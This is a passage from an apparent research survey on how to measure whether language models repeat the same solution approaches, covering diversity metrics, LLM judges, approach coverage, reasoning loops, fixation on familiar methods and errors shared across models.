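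The two annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs. Half the pairs were meant to be the same and half different, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, and 80% is about 60% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 91% in intermediate algebra to 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, where it was only about a third of the way from guessing to perfect. Lee and colleagues settled the disagreements themselves and used the result as their human reference.

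The human labels show that the definition is usable, but they also limit how accurate any automatic measure can appear. If two people with the same written instructions often disagree about geometry, a metric can't match both.

### Shared setup and paraphrase

Compared with these labels, bigram distance and cosine distance had errors in both directions. In one example, solutions A and B both use the discriminant, the quantity that determines how many real roots a quadratic equation has, but do the algebra differently. Solution C uses a different method, but its notation is similar to B's. Both metrics gave a larger distance between A and B than between B and C.

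Lee and colleagues traced such errors to two causes. One is "scaffolding", the text that nearly every correct solution to a problem contains, such as the restated conditions, the usual first steps and the formatting of the answer. To measure it, they took each word in a solution, found the share of correct solutions to the same problem that contain it, and averaged over all the words. The median problem scored 61.2%. Both metrics separated same-approach pairs from different-approach pairs much less well in the half of the problems above that median. When most of the text in two solutions is common setup, a different idea changes only a small part of what the metric compares.

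The other cause is paraphrase. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing their approach. They first made small changes to wording or notation, then also changed the style of presentation, for example from a wordy layout to a compact one. After the small changes alone, two versions of the same approach were typically further apart than two original solutions with different approaches. Changing the presentation as well increased the distance only a little.

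Shared setup makes different approaches look alike, and paraphrase makes the same approach look varied, so diversity scores don't establish whether a model is repeating itself or exploring. Lee and colleagues found that rewarding a model for one of these scores during training can raise the score without adding approaches.

### Grouping solutions with a judge or a list

A language model can apply the written definition directly. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, a problem and a set of correct solutions and asked it to group them by approach. It processed long lists in batches of at most eight, then grouped one representative from each resulting group. Every solution joined its representative's final group. In early trials the model separated solutions that differed only in notation or checking steps, so the final instructions were to merge whenever a distinction was unclear.

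GPT-5.2 matched the human reference on 68 of the 80 pairs (85%), slightly more than the 64 on which the two annotators agreed with each other. It matched the reference on 62 of those 64, which leaves only 6 matches among the 16 pairs where the annotators disagreed. Guessing would get about 8. Lee and colleagues chose the reference labels for those 16 pairs themselves, so there may be no right answer to match. Still, GPT-5.2 did better than guessing only on the pairs where the annotators agreed.

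The test set may also have been easier for this judge than other data would be, because the 20 problems came from a collection that GPT-5.2 had helped to filter by proposing approaches to each problem and confirming that they were distinct. Lee and colleagues repeated the work with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which also matched 85% of the reference labels. It matched 57 of the 64 clear pairs and, by the same subtraction, 11 of the 16 disputed ones. The two judges have the same overall accuracy but use different thresholds.

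Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, used a similar method to compare the proof-writing of recent models. A model summarises the techniques in each correct solution, then groups the summaries. Petrov and colleagues hold that no single grouping is correct, so they tested consistency instead. They grouped all the solutions to a problem, regrouped smaller subsets, and compared the results with the Rand index, the share of pairs of solutions that both groupings put together or both keep apart. The index averaged 88.6% for a mixture of human and model solutions, against 79.4% when the model grouped full texts instead of summaries. Consistency alone proves little, since a judge that put every solution into one group would score 100%, so they also inspected the groups by hand.

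Some researchers ask the judge model for a diversity score instead of a grouping. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) shows GPT-5.4 a set of 32 solutions, asks it to score their diversity from 0 to 10 on reasoning flow, formulas and overall approach, and averages the three scores. Two of these scores can reward surface diversity, because reasoning flow includes differences in the order of steps and the formulas score can rise when the approach has not changed. Readers also can't tell from the average which solutions the judge considered different, as they could from a grouping.

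One way to measure diversity is to compare a model's solutions with a list of approaches that people have already found. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions to competition problems from the Art of Problem Solving website and grouped them by their decisive step, which gave 217 strategies for 80 problems. Two language models then matched each model-written solution to a listed strategy for its problem or marked it as new, and people settled the models' disagreements. The share of listed strategies that a model finds is a coverage figure that people can interpret directly.

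Yang and colleagues' human coders were more consistent at this task than Lee and colleagues' annotators were at theirs. Two people separately coded 30 problems and agreed on 93.3% of decisions about whether a strategy was present. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.865. The two studies' agreement figures measure different things, though, because Yang and colleagues' coders first aligned their provisional labels into a shared list of candidate strategies, which made it easier to decide where one approach ends and another begins.

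### Telling two approaches from three

Lee and colleagues then used the GPT-5.2 groups to test five metrics on many more solutions: n-gram distance, Self-BLEU, cosine distance, the share of distinct equations, and RPD. For each problem, they built two sets of equal size, one with more approaches than the other, and checked whether each metric scored the more varied set higher. They repeated this 500 times per problem and averaged the results. Concordance is the share of pairs ranked correctly, and random ranking would give about 50%.

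The test has three tiers. Tier 1 compares sets of solutions that use one approach with sets that use two, tier 2 compares two with three, and tier 3 compares three with four. The solutions came from three base models, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-32B, and each set in the main test held four solutions.

All five measures did reasonably well in tier 1, but their concordance fell substantially in tiers 2 and 3. They can often distinguish a set that uses one approach from a set that uses several, but they are poor at detecting one more approach in an already varied set. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with six solutions per set, with four other embedding models, and on the harder problems of OlympiadBench.

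Part of the fall comes from the design of the test. Most of these measures compare solutions in pairs, and a set of four solutions contains six pairs. The table shows how many pairs share an approach when the solutions are divided as evenly as possible among the approaches.

| Tier | Less varied set | More varied set | Same-approach pairs, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 solutions from one approach | 2 + 2 | 6 against 2 |
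| 2 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 1 + 1 | 2 against 1 |
| 3 | 2 + 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 against 0 |

Moving from one approach to two changes four of the six pairs, while each later step changes only one. A metric with a moderate error on each pair would lose much of its accuracy in the higher tiers for this reason alone. A perfect metric would rank every set correctly, so the drop in accuracy shows that the metrics have a weakness. But it is not evidence that they work well on simple cases and fail only on subtle ones.

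Lee and colleagues' direct comparison of pairs supports this reading. They measured how often a metric gives a larger distance to a pair with different approaches than to a pair with the same approach. The results were in about the same range as tier 1 and varied widely between problems. Cosine distance was the weakest of the three pairwise measures for every model, n-gram distance was the strongest for two of the three models, and RPD did no better than counting bigrams.

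That last result seems to contradict Ju and colleagues, who found RPD the best method they tried, but the two tests were different. Ju and colleagues had each method search a large pool of very long solutions for the single most different pair, whereas Lee and colleagues compared pairs drawn at random within groups. Summaries may help most when the solutions run to thousands of words and the full-text distances are all close to zero. Ju and colleagues also didn't test n-gram distance, so their results can't show whether bigrams would do as well as RPD.

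### Approach coverage

After a judge has grouped the solutions by approach, simply counting the groups is unfair to models with fewer correct solutions, because a larger sample usually contains more approaches. Lee and colleagues instead use approach coverage (cov@N), the expected number of distinct approaches among N correct samples.

If a model uses approach i in a share qᵢ of its correct solutions, the chance that N correct samples all miss it is (1 − qᵢ)^N. Adding up the chances that each approach appears gives

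cov@N = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N].

The shares are unknown, so Lee and colleagues estimate coverage from M correct solutions, of which nᵢ belong to group i:

estimated cov@N = Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)].

This is the pass@k estimator applied to each approach in turn, with "belongs to group i" in place of "correct".

If a model's correct solutions use one approach 90% of the time, a second 8% and a third 2%, the first is almost certain to appear among 16 correct samples. The second appears with probability 1 − 0.92^16, or about 0.74, and the third with probability 1 − 0.98^16, or about 0.28. The expected number of distinct approaches is the sum of the three probabilities, about 2.01. If the approaches appear 58, 5 and 1 times among 64 correct solutions, the estimator gives 1 + 0.78 + 0.25, or about 2.03.

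A model that splits its correct solutions evenly between two approaches has a cov@16 of 2.00. Another model has almost the same score, but six of its correct samples all use the same approach 53% of the time, compared with 3% for the evenly split model. However, it also has a third approach that the evenly split model lacks.

Other measures computed from the same groups can distinguish them. *FlowBalance* (2026) reports Simpson diversity, which in its usual form is the chance that two solutions drawn at random use different approaches, or 1 − Σ qᵢ². Petrov and colleagues use entropy, −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, which is zero when every solution uses one approach and rises as the shares become more even.

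| Measure | Shares of 90%, 8%, 2% | Shares of 50%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| cov@2 | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| cov@16 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| cov@64 | 2.72 | 2.00 |
| Simpson diversity | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Simpson diversity always equals cov@2 minus 1, so it describes the first two samples. A larger N in cov@N gives rare approaches more weight. Both matter for measuring repetition, because a model may repeat itself heavily over ten attempts and still produce something new by the hundredth. Reporting cov@N at several values of N, or the share of samples that use each approach, would show this pattern, but a single cov@16 can't.

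### Problems a model never solves

Approach diversity is defined only for correct solutions. If a model never solves a problem, there are no correct solutions to group, so cov@N is undefined. The repetition explanation is meant to account for these unsolved problems.

In practice the restriction is tighter. Lee and colleagues drew 64 samples per problem and kept only problems that every version of the 3-billion-parameter model they compared solved at least 16 times, a success rate of at least 25%. Their coverage figures therefore describe how a model varies its solutions to problems it already solves fairly often. Applying them to problems it always fails would be a guess.

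Even on solved problems, the correct solutions are a biased sample of what the model tried. Suppose a model attempts algebra 90% of the time and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, and attempts geometry 10% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those. Out of 100 total attempts, each approach then yields 9 correct solutions on average, so the correct solutions are evenly split although 90% of the attempts used algebra. A model may also try five approaches and succeed with only one, which gives a cov@N of 1.

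Including failed attempts would solve this problem but create another. When Petrov and colleagues scored all solutions instead of only the correct ones, Step-3.5-Flash, an open model, moved from seventh to first for diversity among 13 models. They found that its wrong solutions were often vague, high-level arguments. Such arguments may give a judge little evidence of the method used, and a failed attempt may also switch methods halfway or never settle on one. The variety of a model's failures is worth studying, but it needs a separate definition and new human labels, because the judge's 85% agreement applies only to correct solutions.

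### Approaches that nobody has listed

Comparing model solutions with a list of human ones misses valid approaches that the list's compilers didn't find. The four models that Yang and colleagues tested produced 50 valid strategies that were missing from the reference list, and Petrov and colleagues found that 24% of correct model solutions matched none of their groups of human solutions. Many of the unmatched solutions were in number theory, where models used obscure techniques from the literature, and in geometry, where they often computed with coordinates, complex numbers or trigonometry. Petrov and colleagues warn that this is not evidence of new mathematics, since their collection of human solutions was incomplete.

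A judge without a list can open a new group for an unfamiliar solution, but only if it detects the difference. If it is instructed to merge doubtful cases, it may group an unusual argument with the nearest familiar one. Neither method counts an approach that is absent from both the samples and the list, so a problem with a coverage of 2.0 could have two workable approaches or twenty.

Lee and colleagues screened out problems with few workable approaches by asking GPT-5.2 for four approaches to each problem and having Qwen3-4B try each one eight times. They kept problems with at least three distinct approaches that led to a correct answer. Only 9 of 1,319 GSM8K problems passed, compared with 33% of MATH training problems and 49% of OlympiadBench problems. Low diversity on grade-school problems is therefore probably due at least partly to the problems themselves. The screen misses any approach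 that GPT-5.2 doesn't propose or that Qwen3-4B can't carry out.

### How finely to divide approaches

Any count of approaches depends on how the judge separates one approach from another. If a stricter judge splits the 90% approach from the earlier example into two variants of 45% each, cov@16 rises from about 2.0 to 3.0, even though the model's solutions haven't changed.

Reasonable people would disagree about such divisions. Ju and colleagues tell their judge to count substitution and elimination as the same approach to solving a pair of equations, because both are standard procedures in algebra. They also present the two constant-term solutions as fundamentally different strategies, though someone else could say that the second is the first with the unneeded terms left out. Lee and colleagues' instructions merge solutions that share a one-sentence explanation of why the method works, so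 the pair might well count as one approach under their rule.

The choice of judge also affects the scores. The base model Qwen2.5-3B had a cov@16 of 2.30 with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 2.13 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.03 with Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller open model. A difference of 0.2 between two papers' scores could therefore come entirely from their judges. Comparisons are safest when the same judge, with the same instructions, groups every model's solutions to the same problems.

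## Whether repeated samples follow the same strategy

Repeated reasoning would make many independent attempts fail together only if it recurred across samples, but much of the published evidence is about repetition within a single chain of thought.

### Listing every solution in one chain

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, tested whether models can find all the solutions to a problem that has many. Their benchmark, MuSoBench, contains 1,700 problems. The timetabling problems ask for every class schedule that avoids clashes between courses, teachers and room sizes. The subset-sum problems give a set of whole numbers and ask for every group that adds up to a target. For example, if the set is 3, 5, 8 and 10 and the target is 13, the solutions are 3 with 10 and 5 with 8. A program listed every solution to each problem, so Guan and colleagues could calculate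 recall, the share of valid solutions that a model found.

The study compared models that reason briefly with related models that reason at length: Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off and on, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. After answering, each model rated its confidence in its list from 0 to 100. For the models with brief reasoning, confidence on timetabling differed from recall by more than 78 points on average. Long reasoning narrowed the gap in all three pairs. The gap fell to single digits for o4-mini but stayed above 56 points for the open models.

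Guan and colleagues then asked the models to reconsider their answers. This produced new correct solutions at rates from 0.01% (DeepSeek-V3 on timetabling) to 3.03% (o4-mini on subset sums). They explain these results with a "cognitive-rigidity hypothesis", the idea that a chain of thought narrows too early to a few lines of reasoning and the model then stops searching for others.

The low rates are hard to reconcile with another of their tests. When they added the sentence "Wait, there may be other solutions" after the first answer of a model with brief reasoning, the model found clearly more correct solutions. If one sentence is enough to make the model search again, it had probably stopped too soon, which is a different fault from being unable to leave one line of reasoning.

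Guan and colleagues' direct evidence for the hypothesis is weak. It concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. Attention entropy is high when a model draws on many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, entropy was higher with long reasoning than with brief reasoning, which they take as a sign of wider exploration. In the deepest layers, entropy was lower with long reasoning. They count that as support too, reasoning that a model that has explored widely can then settle on an answer. The measurements come from one small model, and the two modes produce very different text, which could change attention for many reasons. Guan and colleagues didn't test whether spreading a model's attention more widely makes it find more solutions.

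Their own experiment with parallel chains raises a stronger objection. A single long chain from Qwen3-8B recovered 10% of the valid timetables, but 32 separate chains, pooled, recovered 50%. On subset sums, pooling raised recall from 21% to 51%. The model's usual reasoning could therefore reach much of what a single chain missed.

The 32 chains still found far fewer timetables than independent chains could. If every timetable had the same 10% chance of appearing in each chain, 32 chains would find 97% of them. The chains may have kept finding the same timetables, or the problems may have differed in difficulty. If each chain found 20% of the solutions to half the problems and none of the solutions to the rest, pooling would reach 50% without any tendency to repeat.

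Guan and colleagues also found that temperature had little effect on recall, and concluded that it mainly varies the wording. However, they measured the recall of individual chains, which doesn't show how much the chains differ from one another. At a higher temperature, each chain could still list 10% of the timetables while the lists overlap less.

MuSoBench also measures something other than approach diversity. Each solution is a particular timetable or group of numbers, so a model that checked every combination in order would find them all with a single approach.

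### Loops

The most literal repetition is a loop, in which a model writes the same passage over and over until it reaches its length limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. They sampled 20 reasoning chains per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a chain as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or symbols at least 20 times.

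Every model looped at low temperature, and smaller models looped more. Among Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the smallest looped in 76% of its chains and the largest in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on the output of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its chains, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. On hard problems, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its chains, compared with 13% on easy ones.

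Pipis and colleagues trace loops to errors in learning and give a simple model of how one kind arises. Suppose that at some point in the training examples, the reasoning makes progress with probability 1 − p and returns to earlier steps with probability p. The correct step forward depends on the problem, and the model cannot tell it apart from n − 1 others. Going back looks the same every time, so it is easy to learn. The best the model can do is give each of the n possible steps forward a probability of (1 − p)/n, while going back keeps its full probability p.

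With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each way forward gets 14% and going back gets 30%. The examples went forward 70% of the time, but greedy decoding goes back every time and stays in the loop. Sampling at temperature 1 also goes forward 70% of the time, so it leaves the loop, but only one in five of its forward moves is the right one. Pipis and colleagues found similar results when they trained a small model to navigate a branching graph. Greedy decoding reached the goal 5% of the time, and sampling did about as well as guessing among the five branches.

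In a second version of the task, the model could try a branch, return to the start if it was wrong, and try another. The trained model should have chosen evenly among the five branches at each return, but its most probable branch stayed the same from one visit to the next about 80% of the time. Greedy decoding therefore kept going back to the same one or two branches and succeeded only 44% of the time, while sampling succeeded about 99% of the time. This habit came from training, and when Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples to lean slightly towards branches not yet tried, greedy decoding succeeded every time.

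Something similar happens in real chains. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake with the rule for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times. On another, it kept restating an easy fact about sorted pairs of letters. When Pipis and colleagues gave the text leading up to that loop to QwQ-32B, the larger model made substantial progress. The existing text did not force the repetition, because a model that could find the next step was able to continue from it.

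Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that loops begin when the reasoning reaches an impasse, and that a model repeats the same meaning before it repeats the same words. Each repetition then makes another more likely. This order of events favours the inability explanation, since the model repeats itself because it is stuck. Loops largely disappear at the higher temperatures that providers recommend, so they can explain few of the failures in ordinary repeated sampling.

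### The same solution from separate samples

Repetition among fresh samples can come only from the model and the prompt. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) measured this repetition in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on problems whose answers a program can check.) The model gave eight separate replies to each problem. The problems had several valid solutions and covered five domains and three levels of difficulty.

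The eight replies contained an average of 1.71 different correct solutions at the easiest level, 1.16 at the middle level and 1.18 at the hardest. Between 74% and 85% of pairs of correct replies gave the same solution. On the hardest graph problems, all 1,024 replies were correct and 95% of pairs matched, whereas only about 19% would have matched if the model had chosen evenly among the valid solutions. A model that gave one solution 97.5% of the time and a second solution otherwise would produce almost exactly these figures, with 95% of pairs matching and an average of 1.18 different solutions in eight replies.

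*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found the same concentration in six models, using problems whose complete solution sets are known. On every task a model completed, it gave one default solution far more often than an even choice among the solutions would produce. To test whether the models could still find the other solutions, the study added facts to a problem until only one rarely chosen solution fitted. The models usually found it, so the default had not put these solutions out of reach, although adding a fact changes the problem, as the study acknowledges.

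The study's explanation for the defaults is that the model always searches in the same order and gives the first answer it finds. Suppose someone asks for two different whole numbers that add up to 10. A solver that counts up from 1 will return 1 and 9 every time, but it would quickly reach 3 and 7 if a new condition ruled out the earlier pairs. If this explanation is right, asking the model to search in a different order on each request should make its answers more varied.

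Defaults like these matter less for missed solutions than they first appear to. The model doesn't need to look further once it has a valid answer, so its replies show which solution it reaches first. If its first idea fails, it can try another within a long chain of thought. For example, to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 needs, a model can convert the number to decimal and compare it with powers of two, or write each 6 as four binary digits and drop the leading zero. Both methods give 19. Reasoning models often switch back and forth between two such methods to check their work, so labelling each sample with a single approach would understate what the model had tried.

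### Four models and 217 human strategies

Yang and colleagues compared four models with their list of 217 human strategies. They gave each of the 80 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, once asking for a solution and once asking for several distinct strategies. When asked for a solution, every model solved at least 95% of the problems. The table counts the valid strategies the models gave when asked for several.

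| Model | Valid strategies, 80 problems | On the human list (of 217) | Not on the human list | Human strategies found in three runs, 20 problems (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 150 | 34 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 128 | 24 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 130 | 21 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| All four together | 225 | 175 | 50 | not reported |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models are much less flexible than their accuracy suggests, but they compare one reply from a model with everything a community of problem solvers has posted. The human list averages 2.7 strategies per problem, and Gemini's single reply averages 2.3. They didn't ask individual people to list strategies, so we can't tell from their data whether one strong competitor would do better than Gemini. Together, the four models' replies contain 225 valid strategies, slightly more than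 the human list.

The pooled models still missed 42 human strategies, 15 of them in geometry, where they did worst. The human solutions were public, so many may have been in the training data, which makes lack of exposure a less likely explanation for the omissions. However, the prompt asked for concise answers in a fixed format, which may have shortened the lists. Claude's accuracy also fell from 95% to 86% when it was asked for several solutions. It solved eight problems only when asked for a single solution, and one only when asked for several.

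Repeating the prompt on 20 of the problems produced strategies missing from the first replies. DeepSeek's count of strategies on the human list rose from 28 to 36 with a second run, and GPT-5.4's rose from 28 to 34. The third run added less. The four models' separate totals, including strategies not on that list, add up to 144 after one run, 167 after two and 177 after three.

Even a model that chose evenly among its strategies would find fewer new ones with each run, so diminishing returns of this kind don't show that a model is stuck. The 16 human strategies that Gemini had not found after three runs could be ones it rarely lists or would never list, and three runs are too few to tell which.

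The study's design also limits its evidence about repeated failure. Each reply listed several strategies on request, so it shows how many alternatives a model can name rather than which one it chooses in ordinary repeated sampling. The models also solved nearly all of the problems. Even if they could name only two-thirds of the workable strategies, this rarely kept them from solving a problem, because they needed only one.

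### Familiar problems with a changed condition

Repetition causes failure only when the familiar approach doesn't work. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1940s as the Einstellung effect, in which earlier experience gets in the way of solving a new problem. In the classic experiment, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, people could get 100 units by filling the largest jar, then pouring from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice.

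After several problems that could be solved by the same method, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked them to measure 20. The old method works, but so does 23 − 3, and many people never noticed the shorter way. He also asked for 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3, which the old method cannot produce but 28 − 3 can. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a paper on creativity at work, reviews evidence that deep knowledge of a field can also hold experts to the solutions they already know.

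Early tests for the same effect in language models were small or indirect. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) used puzzles from the quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort 16 words into four groups and some words fit a misleading group. GPT-4 did much worse than the show's contestants, but a model may also fail such a puzzle because it doesn't know what connects the words. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Luchins's design. It showed three models sums that needed several steps, followed by sums with a shortcut. The earlier sums mostly helped, but each score was based on only six problems.

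A stored note about strategy can have a far larger effect. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) had GPT-5.4 keep written notes while it worked through 19 puzzles about coloured grids ten times. By the end, the notes held a single strategy involving frames and hollow shapes. The next puzzle only required erasing every object of one colour. GPT-5.4 solved it in all ten attempts without the notes and in none of the ten with them. This is one example, picked to illustrate a failure, but the cause is clear because only the notes differed. Someone who saw only the ten failures might have concluded that the puzzle was too hard for the model.

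Habits from training are harder to isolate because researchers can't remove a model's training. Instead, they change a well-known problem so that its usual solution fails. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students write two new versions of each of 279 hard problems from the MATH benchmark. The original method still works in one version but fails in the other because of a small change to the wording.

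OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94% of the original problems, 95% of the versions that kept the method and 78% of those that broke it. All 18 models did worse on the versions that broke the method. Habit cannot be the only reason, because the students were also told to make these problems require harder mathematics. To estimate how much of the drop came from habit, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to carrying over the familiar solution.

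In one example of such an error, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. In the original problem, the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the altered version, the presentations have an order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. The second presenter can be anyone, the first then has two possible seats and the third has one, so 20 of the 720 possible ordered choices of presenters work, a chance of 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that the three must sit together, but left out the order and answered 1/12.

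Huang and colleagues then ran the same problem 20 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it right in 10 runs, and only three of its 10 mistakes came from the familiar solution. On another altered problem, o1-mini was right in 15 of 20 runs, and all five of its mistakes came from the familiar solution. It gave every value that fitted the equation, as the original problem required, instead of only the smallest. On both problems, some samples repeated the familiar solution and others avoided it. Six attempts at either problem would almost certainly have produced at least one right answer.

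*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem of difficulty by making some questions easier. It includes 80 variations on ten famous puzzles, each changed so that the answer is nearly trivial, along with 84 altered mathematics problems. In the Fibonacci problem, the number of rabbits normally grows each month, but one variation makes the pair permanently infertile. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and calculated the usual sequence. In another case, a model treated the statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi as a typing error. The table gives average accuracy on the altered puzzles over 16 samples per question.

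| Models compared | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-4o and o3-mini | 59% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30% | 38% |

The altered puzzles need almost no reasoning, so a low score can't come from a lack of mathematical skill. The models also usually took the new condition into account at the start. According to an LLM judge that checked the opening of each chain, Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning did so in 96% of its chains on the puzzles, but only 38% of those chains reached the correct answer.

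A model trained on thousands of copies of the Fibonacci problem might reasonably treat an altered version as a mistake by the user. Jang and colleagues tested this on the altered AIME problems by telling Qwen3-32B that the question contained no errors and that it should follow the instructions exactly. Accuracy rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording, compared with 73% on the original problems. Treating the changes as user mistakes therefore explains at most some of the failures.

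Cutting the reasoning short had a larger effect. When Jang and colleagues forced an answer after 2,000 tokens, accuracy on the altered AIME problems reached 51%, but accuracy on the originals dropped to 29%. The extra reasoning helps models solve the originals, but it is also where they fall back on the familiar solution when a problem has been altered.

These results don't show that longer reasoning makes models more rigid in general. In the table, extended reasoning made no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash and improved QwQ-32B's score. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested newer models on disguised versions of famous probability problems, and models without extended reasoning did worst. One problem was based on the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and does better by switching after the host opens a losing one. In the altered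 version the contestant should stay, but several models still advised switching.

Larger models don't clearly avoid the effect either. *MedEinst* (2026) built medical cases that resemble a common diagnosis but contain subtle evidence against it, and found no meaningful relation between a model's size and how often it was misled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than smaller models at ordinary diagnosis but was misled 61% of the time.

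Altered problems show that familiar solutions can displace correct ones even when the correct one is easy. Results on these problems overstate how often this happens, because the problem writers looked for cases where it would. On most problems the familiar approach works, which is why it is familiar. An average accuracy of 37% over 16 samples also means that many samples did not repeat the familiar mistake. If a problem has a 37% success rate, 16 independent attempts will all fail less than once in a thousand times. But the average could hide a few true blind spots, puzzles on which every sample failed.

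### Different models, same wrong answers

When one model's attempts keep failing, switching to another model helps less if the two share habits, as models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It covered 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another.

On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong option at random would agree a third of the time. Many pairs agreed far more often. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, and Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X, which have no publicly known connection, did so on 99.9%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so switching from one strong model to another may add less variety than mixing weaker ones.

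*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can make majority voting less accurate. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84%, less than the 91% of the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions, which the paper presents as evidence that the models collectively know the answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on questions with four options, 15 models guessing at random would include the right answer about 99% of the time.

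Some answers counted as shared errors may be correct, because the answer key itself may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in a general-knowledge benchmark, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option. Either a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key would produce that pattern.

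Agreement on a multiple-choice option is also weak evidence of shared reasoning, since two models can reach the same wrong option in different ways. Results from studies of whole solutions are more mixed. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, all 15 pairs of models shared default solutions on the controlled tasks. In Yang and colleagues' study of competition problems, however, the four models together found 25 more human strategies than the best single model did. Models may therefore share default solutions but differ in the other strategies they can find.

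### New proofs of open problems

The strongest counterexample to the view that language models always repeat familiar reasoning comes from research mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged that the proof uses a completely new construction.

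This result is better evidence of range than solutions to competition problems. A model may have read an unusual solution to an old competition problem, but this conjecture had no known proof for it to read. The approaches that specialists found natural had also failed. If models could only recombine their habitual reasoning, a new construction of this kind should not have appeared.

The proof shows that a system reached an unfamiliar approach at least once, but not how often it would do so, which is what the repetition explanation is about. Suppose a model uses familiar ideas in 999 of every 1,000 attempts and tries something new in the other one. In 10,000 attempts, with a reliable way to check proofs, it would almost certainly try something new several times, and the published result would look the same as that of a model that explored widely. In ten attempts, the first model would have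 a 99% chance of producing only familiar ideas.

Successes are also more likely to be made public than failures. To learn from open problems whether models repeat familiar reasoning, researchers would need the failed attempts too, with a count of the different approaches tried. They would also need to know how far the prompts, the people involved or the cooperation of many agents had moved the search away from its usual starting points.

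## Telling unreachable solutions from unsampled ones

No number of failed attempts proves that a solution is unreachable, but researchers can narrow down why the attempts failed by changing one condition and trying again. The table lists the changes they can make and what each result would mean.

| Test | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Draw more samples | An attempt succeeds, so the solution was unsampled | The chance of success per attempt is probably below a limit that depends on the number of attempts |
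| Check the answer key | The key is wrong, so the failures are not evidence about the model | The failures stand |
| Change the decoding rule | The unaltered model can write the solution | One more way of choosing tokens missed it |
| Alter the model's internal state | The model can produce the answer after outside interference, but perhaps not without it | Almost nothing, because there are endless other alterations to try |
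| Score a known solution | Its probability is high enough for sampling to find it | Almost nothing, because any long text is improbable |
| Supply the key idea | The model can carry out the solution once it has the idea | The model can't carry it out, or the hint was poor |

### Drawing more samples

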